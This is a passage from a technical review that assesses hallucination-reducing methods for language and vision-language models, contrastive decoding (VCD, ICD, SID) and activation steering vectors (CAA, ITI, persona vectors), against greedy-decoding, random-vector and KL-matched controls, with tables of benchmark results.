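Yin and colleagues also dispute the premise that hallucinations come mainly from habits of language. When they asked LLaVA how many uncut fruits were in a picture, it wrongly answered four. Its answer fell to three, two and then zero as they added noise to the picture, but with VCD it answered four again. In their view, the model had failed to connect the word "uncut" with the right parts of the picture, an error that adding noise does not expose. This is a single example, but VCD has no obvious way to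 fix this kind of mistake.

### Two sham methods

If a push towards "yes" explains the gains, a cruder push should produce them too. Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other is a close-call rule, which changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are within a set distance of each other. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding:

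| Method | COCO-Random | COCO-Popular | COCO-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| SID | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Sham: close-call rule | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

The close-call rule beat VCD in all nine COCO tests Yin and colleagues ran across three models. On A-OKVQA and GQA, VCD reduced accuracy in all twelve tests on the two sizes of LLaVA, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. The close-call rule lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA-Adversarial even further than VCD did, to 76.4%.

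A push towards "yes" doesn't fully explain VCD's effect. On A-OKVQA-Random, VCD moved LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of "yes" answers from 45% to 52%, closer to the correct 50%, yet accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.8%. The close-call rule produced nearly the same share of "yes" answers and an accuracy of 89.0%, so the rest of VCD's effect was harmful on that set.

The sham methods show that a method can gain on POPE without making better use of the image. VCD and SID may still make better use of it, because two methods can reach the same score by correcting different answers. Finding out whether they do requires looking at individual questions.

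### From sampling to greedy decoding

The plausibility constraint explains part of the original gains, which were measured against sampling. Yin and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA is asked whether there is a cell phone in a picture that has none. The model gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%. Greedy decoding therefore always answers "no", correctly, while sampling answers "yes" about once in eleven tries.

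The constraint's cut-off here is 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%. The probability of "yes" is just below that, so "no" is the only answer left. Sampling now gives the same result as greedy decoding, even without contrasting two images.

For a two-way question, this happens whenever the less likely answer has a probability below 1/11, or 9.1%. Otherwise, both answers remain possible and sampling is still random. The constraint should therefore recover only part of the difference between sampling and greedy decoding, which matches the results. Averaged over the three COCO sets, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 82.1% with sampling, 83.8% with sampling plus the constraint, and 85.5% with greedy decoding.

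VCD with sampling scored 84.9%, so the constraint accounts for 1.7 of its 2.8 points there. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA's popular and adversarial sets, the constraint alone came within 0.1 points of VCD. This supports Yin and colleagues' claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain on those sets, but the claim is overstated for COCO. The push towards "yes" probably accounts for some of the remaining gain. The formula also doubles the clean logits, which makes the more likely answer even more likely. If the noisy run gives both answers equal probability, an answer with a 70% probability rises to 84%, the same as when sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

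ICD scored the same as the constraint alone, to one decimal place, in all six tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO and A-OKVQA. Unless someone copied the figures by mistake, the misleading prompt contributed nothing.

Results in the supplement to the VCD paper had already suggested that the constraint was important. On MME, a broader benchmark of questions about images, VCD's perception score was 1,299 with no constraint, 1,341 at the usual fraction of 0.1 and 1,474 at 0.5. Yin and colleagues list 1,475 for plain greedy decoding. Leng and colleagues took the rise as support for including the constraint, but they didn't test the constraint without the contrast.

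Two later papers retested VCD, making it possible to check how much its gain depends on the baseline. Su, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method in *Activation Steering Decoding*. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) critiqued it in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table gives VCD's effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, averaged over the three COCO sets.

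| Tested by | Gain over sampling | Gain over greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | +3.3 | not reported for all three sets |
| Yin and colleagues | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| Su and colleagues | +3.9 | 0.0 |
| Bendre and colleagues | not reported | −0.4 |

The original result replicates well in its original setup, but the average gain disappears when the method is compared with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is the natural choice for a one-word answer and needs only one run of the model.

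### Whether the correction tracks hallucination

A useful correction should push harder against "yes" when the object is absent. Bendre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the 9,000 COCO questions. For each question, they calculated the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" in the clean and impaired runs, then subtracted the impaired run's margin from the clean run's. This difference is how far contrastive decoding shifts the answer towards "yes". They compared the shift on about 260 questions where the model had wrongly answered "yes" with the shift on 3,453 where "yes" was right.

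Their main measure is the AUC, which here is the probability that the correction pushes a randomly chosen hallucination more strongly towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 means the correction is unrelated to hallucination, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

| Method | AUC | Average shift, hallucinated "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" | Hallucinations pushed further towards "yes" |
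|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is indistinguishable from chance. The median margin for these "yes" answers was 3.16, which corresponds to a probability of about 96%. VCD's average shift would raise the probability of a hallucination with that margin to 99.8%. ICD usually makes hallucinations less likely, but a shift of −0.17 would only lower the probability from 96% to 95%.

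A weak result could also mean that the test was insensitive, so Bendre and colleagues checked its sensitivity. They used a probe that estimates whether the object is present to build an artificial correction, which pushed against "yes" when the object seemed absent. This correction had an AUC of about 0.89 by the same calculation. They then added small amounts of a selective correction to each method's shifts until the AUC rose detectably. The amounts needed were 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' average shifts, so the test would have detected a selective effect of any practical size.

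They repeated the comparison at every layer with the logit lens. From layer 8 on, probes could detect whether the object was present, and from layer 12 on, whether the model was hallucinating. VCD's shift stayed near zero up to that point and peaked at layer 19. Later layers then reversed about four fifths of it. The logit lens can be misleading at middle layers, but the AUCs in the table come from the final layer, where its readings are the model's actual output.

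The paper concludes that the correction is unrelated to hallucination. That is right for VCD but too strong for SID, whose AUC of 0.691 is well above chance. SID pushes correct answers towards "yes" about twice as hard as it pushes hallucinations, so its shifts contain some information about the image. Bendre and colleagues object that hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in these shifts. But only 7% of the "yes" answers are hallucinations, and with a group that rare, the share of variation explained would be low even if the correction were moderately informative.

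Their stronger argument is that SID's information doesn't help in practice. They replaced the contrast with a single constant and added it to the "yes" margin of every question, regardless of the image. The best constant reached an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.9% for SID and 85.0% for both VCD and ICD. They chose that constant on the test questions, but one number can't overfit 9,000 questions by much. They also replaced each method's shifts with that method's average shift, which needs no such choice. On this benchmark, removing the variation between questions in this way raised VCD to 86.5% and SID to 86.4%, and lowered ICD by 0.1 points.

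### Captions and random noise

Captions are a fairer test of these methods because pushing the model towards "yes" can't help. Yin and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, CHAIR-S worsened from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. Bendre and colleagues captioned 500 COCO images with three models. They also tested sampling under the plausibility constraint without contrast. Their CHAIR-S scores are below, with CHAIR-I in brackets.

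| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 (17.3) | 31.2 (10.4) | 33.5 (9.1) |
| Greedy | 50.0 (13.9) | 22.8 (7.3) | 29.4 (8.1) |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 (16.3) | 23.5 (7.5) | 29.7 (8.4) |
| VCD | 57.2 (17.4) | 28.8 (8.9) | 33.5 (9.5) |
| SID | 51.8 (15.0) | 29.6 (9.9) | 33.2 (9.3) |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate of hallucination on every model. The constraint alone had a lower rate than VCD on all three models and a lower rate than SID on two. With 500 captions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so SID's small lead over the constraint on LLaVA could be chance. The abstract extends the conclusion to ICD, but the paper gives no ICD scores for captions.

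In captions, the constraint moves sampling only part of the way to greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between LLaVA's constrained and greedy answers to open-ended questions, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The overlap was 0.34 with no constraint, 0.41 at the usual fraction of 0.1, and 0.97 at a fraction of 1, which leaves only the top token. Even a partial move can matter, because it removes unlikely tokens that lead the rest of a caption into error.

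They also replaced the contrast with random noise. At each step, they drew numbers with the same average and spread as the method's real adjustments, added them to the clean logits and applied the constraint as usual. If the pattern of the adjustments mattered, captions should have got worse. Replacing VCD's adjustments with noise lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-S from 57.2% to 51.4%, while replacing SID's hardly changed it (51.8% and 51.5%). For captions, VCD's adjustments thus seem worse than noise, and SID's seem no better than noise.

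Another of their tests is less convincing. Among object words that appeared in the captions, every method raised the logits of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them. But a word with a raised logit is more likely to appear in the caption, so this sample is biased towards raised logits. Whether a logit goes up or down also means little on its own, because the softmax depends only on the differences between tokens' logits.

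An appendix avoids the selection problem by looking at the ten most likely candidates at each step. In this analysis, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones on all three models. On LLaVA, the average changes were +0.51 for real objects and −0.19 for hallucinated ones. This agrees with SID's above-chance AUC on POPE. SID appears to pick up a signal about the image, but one too weak to produce better captions than greedy decoding.

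### Gains that remain over greedy decoding

Despite the critiques, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) appeared after Yin and colleagues' paper and reports large POPE gains over sampling, with the usual constraint of 0.1. Its comparison has the same weakness as the original comparisons. *Watch Closely* (2025) evaluates its captions more carefully, comparing them with greedy decoding and beam search as well as sampling.

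The weakness also depends on the model. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.7 to 0.8 points higher with sampling than with greedy decoding on all three POPE sets. A method compared with sampling there would gain nothing from the constraint alone. But Bendre and colleagues found that sampling was much worse than greedy decoding for the same model's captions.

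Other researchers have tried to design a better impaired run. *Mask What Matters* (2026) masks objects in the image instead of covering the whole image with noise, and reports gains on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. This could in principle be more selective than VCD, because masking removes the evidence for a real object but there is nothing to mask for an absent one. Bendre and colleagues' test would show whether it is more selective in practice.

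Some newer methods do report gains over greedy decoding. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) improved POPE accuracy by up to 10.2 points, but it also corrected a bias towards "yes", so a constant shift towards "no" might achieve much of the same gain. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) reports an average POPE gain of 6.4 points over greedy decoding. It also improved captions, where rebalancing "yes" and "no" answers can't help. CHAIR-S fell from 51% to 46% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 58% to 42% on InstructBLIP, while VCD left it unchanged on LLaVA-1.5-7B and raised it by a point on InstructBLIP.

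The most detailed evidence of a remaining gain comes from Su and colleagues, who combine contrastive decoding with steering. They had the model caption 1,000 COCO images and marked each sentence that mentioned an absent object. At every layer, they averaged the token activations separately for marked and unmarked sentences, and used the difference as a steering vector. Their method then runs the model twice, steering it away from hallucination in one run and towards it in the other, and contrasts the two runs.

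Its POPE gains over greedy decoding were largest where the model's answers were most skewed towards one answer. The shares of "yes" answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores.

| Model | Question sets | Accuracy | "Yes" answers (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | 85.1 → 88.0 | 56% → 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | A-OKVQA | 79.0 → 85.1 | 71% → 54% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 76.6 → 83.5 | 73% → 53% |
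| Qwen-VL-Chat | COCO | 86.4 → 88.1 | 48% → 49% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | A-OKVQA | 85.9 → 87.3 | 49% → 50% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | GQA | 75.2 → 83.8 | 27% → 41% |

Rebalancing could explain much of the 6-to-9-point gains in three of these rows, but it can't easily explain Qwen-VL-Chat's gains of 1.7 points on COCO and 1.4 points on A-OKVQA, where the balance hardly changed.

The caption results are stronger evidence. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 51.0% to 40.0%, while the share of real objects the captions mentioned fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The model therefore didn't avoid errors simply by describing less. The starting CHAIR-S score is close to the 50.0% that Bendre and colleagues measured with greedy decoding, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a weak baseline. Scores on six general benchmarks mostly held steady or rose.

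The gain may be narrower than it looks, because Su and colleagues built the steering vector from the same 80 kinds of object that CHAIR counts. They acknowledge that the vector may not help with wrong colours, positions or actions. They didn't try random vectors of the same size, so some or all of the gain may come from disturbing the activations rather than from the vector's direction.

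## Steering vectors built from pairs of contrasting answers

Su and colleagues made their steering vector from captions with and without hallucinated objects. For text, researchers often use pairs of answers to the same question instead, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Like ITI, CAA adds the difference between two averages to a model's activations, but it needs no probes and no search for attention heads, so it is easy to apply to new behaviours. Researchers have tried it on dozens of them, which provides good evidence on how often a steering vector fails.

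### How CAA builds and applies a vector

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) started from questions with two options, one showing a behaviour and the other showing its opposite. For hallucination, they used 1,000 questions written by GPT-4. One is whether the Marauder's Map, a magical object from the Harry Potter books, played a role in the United States entering the First World War, and the hallucinating option is that it did.

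They run the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the hallucinating option at the end and once with the letter of the accurate option. Each time they record the residual stream at that letter, at one chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

v = (1/N) × sum of [a(question, hallucinating letter) − a(question, accurate letter)]

The two runs differ by a single token, so the subtraction removes most of what the question contributes. The hallucinating option is A for half the questions and B for the other half, which should also cancel any difference between the letters.

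During generation, CAA multiplies the vector by a strength α and adds it to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt. A positive α should increase hallucination and a negative α should reduce it. Layer 13 of 32 worked best on Llama 2 7B Chat. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out a major limitation of CAA, which is that the shift is the same no matter how much of the behaviour is already present. ITI shares this limitation.

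### The first results for hallucination

Panickssery and colleagues reported that the hallucination vector worked in both directions, with little effect on general ability. These are their scores with α at −1, 0 and 1:

| Test | Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hallucinating option | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the hallucinating option | Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
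| Hallucination in written answers, rated 0 to 10 by GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B Chat | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Probability of the correct answer on MMLU | Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On the 7B model, subtracting the vector cut the probability of the hallucinating option by about half but lowered the rating of written answers by only a fifth. Each of these tests used 50 questions.

The MMLU result is worse than it looks because Panickssery and colleagues converted the questions to a two-option format, where guessing gives 0.50. The unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance, and subtracting the hallucination vector removed nearly half of that margin. This was the largest loss among the seven behaviours they tested, and it came from steering in the direction a developer would want.

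"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" did not report a TruthfulQA score for the hallucination vector. Its TruthfulQA test used a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Subtracting that vector raised the average probability of the true answer by 1 point on the 7B model and 2 points on the 13B model. The original evidence for CAA as a truthfulness method was much weaker than the evidence for ITI.

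### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector can raise the average even if it fails on many individual questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of how often this happens. The test applied CAA vectors built for 40 datasets, including TruthfulQA, to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

For each question, they took the logit of the letter that matches the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other letter. They measured this difference at seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and used its slope as their measure of steerability.

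Suppose the difference on one question is −3, −1 and 1 when α is −1, 0 and 1. The slope is 2, so the vector works as intended. On another question, the difference is 0, −1 and −2, so the slope is −1 and the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. The average slope of 0.5 looks like a modest success, although the vector failed on one of the two questions.

Tan and colleagues found this kind of variation in every behaviour they tested. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half of the inputs.

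Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some datasets were easier to steer when the matching answer was A, and others when it was B. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", steering tended to work better towards "Yes". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and words in the training pairs, which stops a vector from just pointing towards "A". But the same vector can still have a larger effect when the matching answer is A. These factors explained much of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others.

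The hallucination questions may have a related problem. In the map example, the accurate option begins with "No" and the hallucinated one with "Yes". If that is typical, the vector partly represents disagreement with the user, much as a direction learned from TruthfulQA can include a preference for negation. This is an inference from the published examples, and nobody seems to have measured it for this vector.

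Tan and colleagues also applied each vector under new prompts, some encouraging the behaviour and some discouraging it. Datasets that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effect was usually weaker. Vectors carried over better between prompts that produced similar behaviour in the unsteered model. This relationship was weak, but it is a problem for developers, who would use steering to get behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

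Steerability was also similar across the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Whether steering fails therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

### What predicts failure

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the training pairs that a steering vector would be unreliable. They tested 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

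One warning sign was that the differences between paired answers varied in direction from pair to pair. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose two pairs have differences of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the steering vector is still (1, 0), but the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector captures little of what separates the answers in either pair.

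The other warning sign was overlap between the two groups of activations. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages and calculated a discriminability index:

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ × (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

They scaled the line so that the groups' averages fall at 1 and −1. A standard deviation of 0.5 in each group then gives a d′ of 4 and very little overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and heavy overlap. Datasets with closer agreement and a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

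Using more pairs doesn't seem to fix poor steering. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared vectors computed from random subsets of the pairs with a vector built from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine similarity was already above 0.95 for most datasets. Vectors that needed more pairs to stabilise tended to steer badly. Collecting thousands of pairs for a behaviour whose vector steers badly will probably make the vector estimate more precise without improving the steering.

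Better prompts didn't help much either. Braun tried seven ways of prompting the behaviour when recording activations, using different combinations of instructions, worked examples and answer letters. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but none was clearly best.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. The correlations support this, but they come from one model and multiple-choice questions, and poorly written datasets could produce the same pattern. The thesis also shows that other linear methods can find a direction that separates the two groups even for a dataset that is hard to steer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods were fitted to the same 1,000 activations they then separated. In 4,096 dimensions, some direction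 will almost always separate 1,000 points.

### Likelihoods of whole answers

A multiple-choice test measures the choice between two letters, which may not predict what a model writes. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, therefore compared CAA and ITI on full answers, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Their measure works as follows:

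1. They take 50 open-ended questions and have GPT-4 write continuations that match the behaviour and continuations that don't. For truthfulness, these are true and hallucinated answers.
2. They calculate the log-likelihood of every continuation with and without the intervention.
3. They rescale the values for each run, using the average of its most likely hallucinated continuation and its least likely true one. This makes different behaviours easier to compare.
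4. They select the hardest cases, which are the true continuations that the unsteered model found least likely and the hallucinated ones it found most likely.
5. They report the average rise for the true continuations and the average fall for the hallucinated ones. Both numbers should be positive.

| Intervention | Change measured | Hardest 25% | Hardest 50% | Hardest 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | rise in true continuations | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
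| ITI | fall in hallucinated continuations | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| CAA, hallucination vector subtracted | rise in true continuations | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CAA, hallucination vector subtracted | fall in hallucinated continuations | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

ITI made non-hallucinated answers more likely and hallucinated answers less likely by similar amounts. CAA mainly made hallucinated answers less likely, except in the hardest quarter, where both of its effects were small. Reporting the two effects separately is useful because an intervention can make all text less likely. A vector for short-sighted choices did this, so it scored well on the answers it was meant to suppress but had a negative score on those it was meant to promote.

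The result is encouraging for ITI because it comes from researchers who weren't promoting a rival method. But the values are rescaled log-likelihoods, so 0.08 can't be read as 8 points of accuracy or converted into a number of false statements avoided. The unsteered model already preferred true continuations in nearly all cases, which left little to correct. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Llama might never produce similar ones. Finally, Pres and colleagues used a ready-made ITI model from likenneth that also shifts the prompt's activations, so they tested a close variant of the published method.

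They also give an example in which steering worked on a multiple-choice question but not on the open-ended version. They told the model in its system prompt never to accept changes from users, then added a vector meant to make it accept them. When asked if it would speak more formally, the model agreed if it was given options A and B, but without the options it said it couldn't change its tone without authorization. This shows that the format can matter, but not how often, because it is one sampled answer to one question. It also concerns a different behaviour from truthfulness.

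### Written answers from newer models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, makes a broader comparison across four instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, Raj chose the steering layer and strength on validation data and then fixed them. In the main settings, scores could fall by no more than 3 points on any of three general benchmarks, including MMLU.

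Raj then tested the hallucination vectors on 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions, steering each of four models in two directions. Seven of the eight results moved as intended, so subtracting the vector shifted at least three of the four models towards true answers.

The same vectors did not reduce hallucination when the models wrote their own answers. A judge model rated hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with the vector either added or subtracted. The test used only 24 prompts per model, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings, so the small rise may not be real. But a developer who looked only at the TruthfulQA results would have expected hallucination to fall clearly.

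The benchmarks Raj used to limit the damage also did not detect some of it. Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points across all seven behaviours. Each test used only 64 problems, and just 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear loss, so the average is more informative than any single result.

The poor results on written answers may be due to how Raj built the vectors, which was to follow the original method and take activations from multiple-choice pairs. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, built theirs from full responses. They collected the model's responses to the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to hallucinate and the other telling it to do the opposite. They then removed the system prompts, ran the model on the questions and responses, and took activations either averaged over the whole response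 or from its last token. The table gives hallucination scores for written answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the layer that did best on validation data.

| Model | Whole response: unsteered → steered | Last token: unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 → 1.00 | 0.24 → 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 → 0.98 | 0.25 → 0.39 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.15 → 0.86 | 0.13 → 0.48 |

Vectors averaged over whole responses can clearly change what newer models write, and using only the last token loses much of the effect. However, Hundia and colleagues steered only towards hallucination, so these results don't show that subtracting the same vectors would improve accuracy. Making a model invent things is much easier than making it more accurate, because it requires no knowledge.

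Hundia and colleagues also tested whether developers could use Braun's d′ to choose a layer instead of trying every one. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best possible gain on multiple choice. For written answers, it achieved 89% with whole-response vectors but only 33% with last-token vectors. On multiple choice, this shortcut worked least well for hallucination.

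They had less success predicting whether steering had worked on a particular answer. On multiple-choice questions, an activation's position along the steering line identified hallucinated answers almost perfectly. In written answers, the same check was too unreliable across behaviours and models for a developer to depend on it to catch failed steering.

Changing the writing task can weaken a vector too. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors extracted with prompts that asked for a particular style. Their effects dropped significantly when the models wrote summaries and emails.

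### Persona vectors and steering during training

Anthropic's persona vectors are directions for character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that an automated process can extract a vector from only a written description of the trait. Subtracting the vector during generation should suppress the trait.

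A team in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training it on 1,000 facts about events that occurred after its original training data ended. The concern was that a model trained to state unfamiliar facts might also learn to state things it has no basis for. The training raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination.

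Subtracting the hallucination vector during generation returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100. But accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%, and the MMLU score dropped substantially. One possible reason is that recently learned facts and made-up ones are both unlike the model's original training data, so the vector suppresses both.

The team then added the vector during training and removed it afterwards. The vector supplies the shift towards hallucination that the training data would otherwise produce, so training changes the weights less in that direction. Hallucination again ended at about its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79%, and the MMLU score was largely unaffected.

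The comparison favours steering during training, but that affects the final weights, so it is not an inference-time intervention. In this experiment, both versions only undid damage from the new training, so neither made the original model more truthful. The hallucination score came from a narrow test of 20 questions with ten answers each.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, also train the effect of steering into the model's weights. They train part of a single layer so that the model answers questions it can answer correctly and declines the others. They report 30 to 40% less hallucination on several sets of short factual questions. By design, some of this reduction comes from declining to answer, so its value depends on how many correct answers the model also stops giving.

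### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can also try to reduce false statements with a prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues compared steering to a system prompt that told the model to be very accurate and to assume things were true only if it had evidence. The prompt lowered the probability of the hallucinating option from 0.54 to 0.47. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.42, with or without the prompt.

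The vector beat this prompt on a test of 50 multiple-choice questions. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might have done more. They didn't report MMLU scores for the prompt, so it isn't clear whether the prompt would have reduced general ability as the vector did.

A much larger comparison favours prompting. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested ways of making Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. They used 500 concepts for each layer tested. One method was a difference-of-means vector, which is like CAA but doesn't need paired examples.

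A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the instruction.

Prompting scored higher than every existing steering method, and further training came second. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting concepts in text, but were worse than prompting at adding them. Li and colleagues similarly found with ITI that the direction that best classified answers was not the best one for changing them.

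*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's low ranking of sparse autoencoders, which find directions in a model's activations without labelled examples. But prompting has remained a standard comparison, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) includes it in all its tests.

AxBench's result may not apply to truthfulness. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, but an instruction to avoid false statements only helps if the model can tell which statements are false. A steering vector could in principle do better than such an instruction by drawing on information that the model represents but doesn't use. But in the closest evidence, ITI added little or nothing when the prompt already included worked examples.

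## Whether steering acts on truth alone

A steering vector can raise a truthfulness score without acting on truth. The true and false answers used to build the vector usually differ in other ways too, and adding any large vector disturbs the model. Even a vector that makes true answers more likely may also change behaviour that the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Random vectors as a control

The usual check is to swap the steering vector for a random one of the same length, as Li and colleagues did for ITI. If the real vector does better, researchers often conclude that its effect is specific to the concept it was built for.

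Comparing a steering vector with a random one is a weak test of whether steering acts on truth alone. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost exactly at right angles to any vector chosen in advance. Their cosine similarity averages zero, with a typical deviation of about 1/√d for d dimensions, or 0.014 for Qwen3-14B, an open model whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. A random control can therefore show that the effect takes more than a disturbance, but it can't rule out that a vector for disagreement or negation would work just as well.

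*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives an example with vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. On the Qwen model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.54 and a random vector only 0.18, but three structured comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. On the Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.09. Both intended vectors would have passed a test against a random vector alone, although only the Llama one was selective.

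Matching vectors by length is also a problem, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested a vector that makes a small model rely more on text supplied by the user. At each of five strengths, this vector disturbed the model's predictions 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a random vector did. A steering vector may therefore outperform a random one partly because it disturbs the model more overall.

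### Matching vectors by how much they disturb the model

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, compared vectors that disturb unrelated text by the same amount. They ran the model on neutral prompts with and without steering, and measured the change in its next-token probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum of p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] over all tokens

Here p is the distribution without steering and q is the distribution with it. The divergence is zero if they are identical. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector until its average divergence over 16 tokens was between 0.09 and 0.11. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so a vector with a divergence of 0.025 at a strength of 1 reaches 0.1 at a strength of about 2.

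They tested a CAA vector against sycophancy on Qwen3-14B, using 128 questions. The score was the difference between the logits of the two answers, as in the work of Tan and colleagues. They compared the vector with 320 controls of each of three kinds:

- **Random vectors**, which can point anywhere.
- **High-variation vectors**, which are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
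- **Sign-randomised vectors**, which come from the same answer pairs as the CAA vector. Before averaging the differences, a coin flip for each pair decides whether to reverse its difference. This is meant to remove the consistent link to sycophancy and keep everything else about the construction.

The CAA vector raised the score by 4.23 on average. The p-values below are adjusted for the three comparisons, and Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 in advance.

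| Control | Effect that 95% of controls fell below | Controls that beat the CAA vector | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| High-variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The vector passed against the first two kinds but narrowly failed against the sign-randomised ones. It would have passed that test too under the more common threshold of 0.05.

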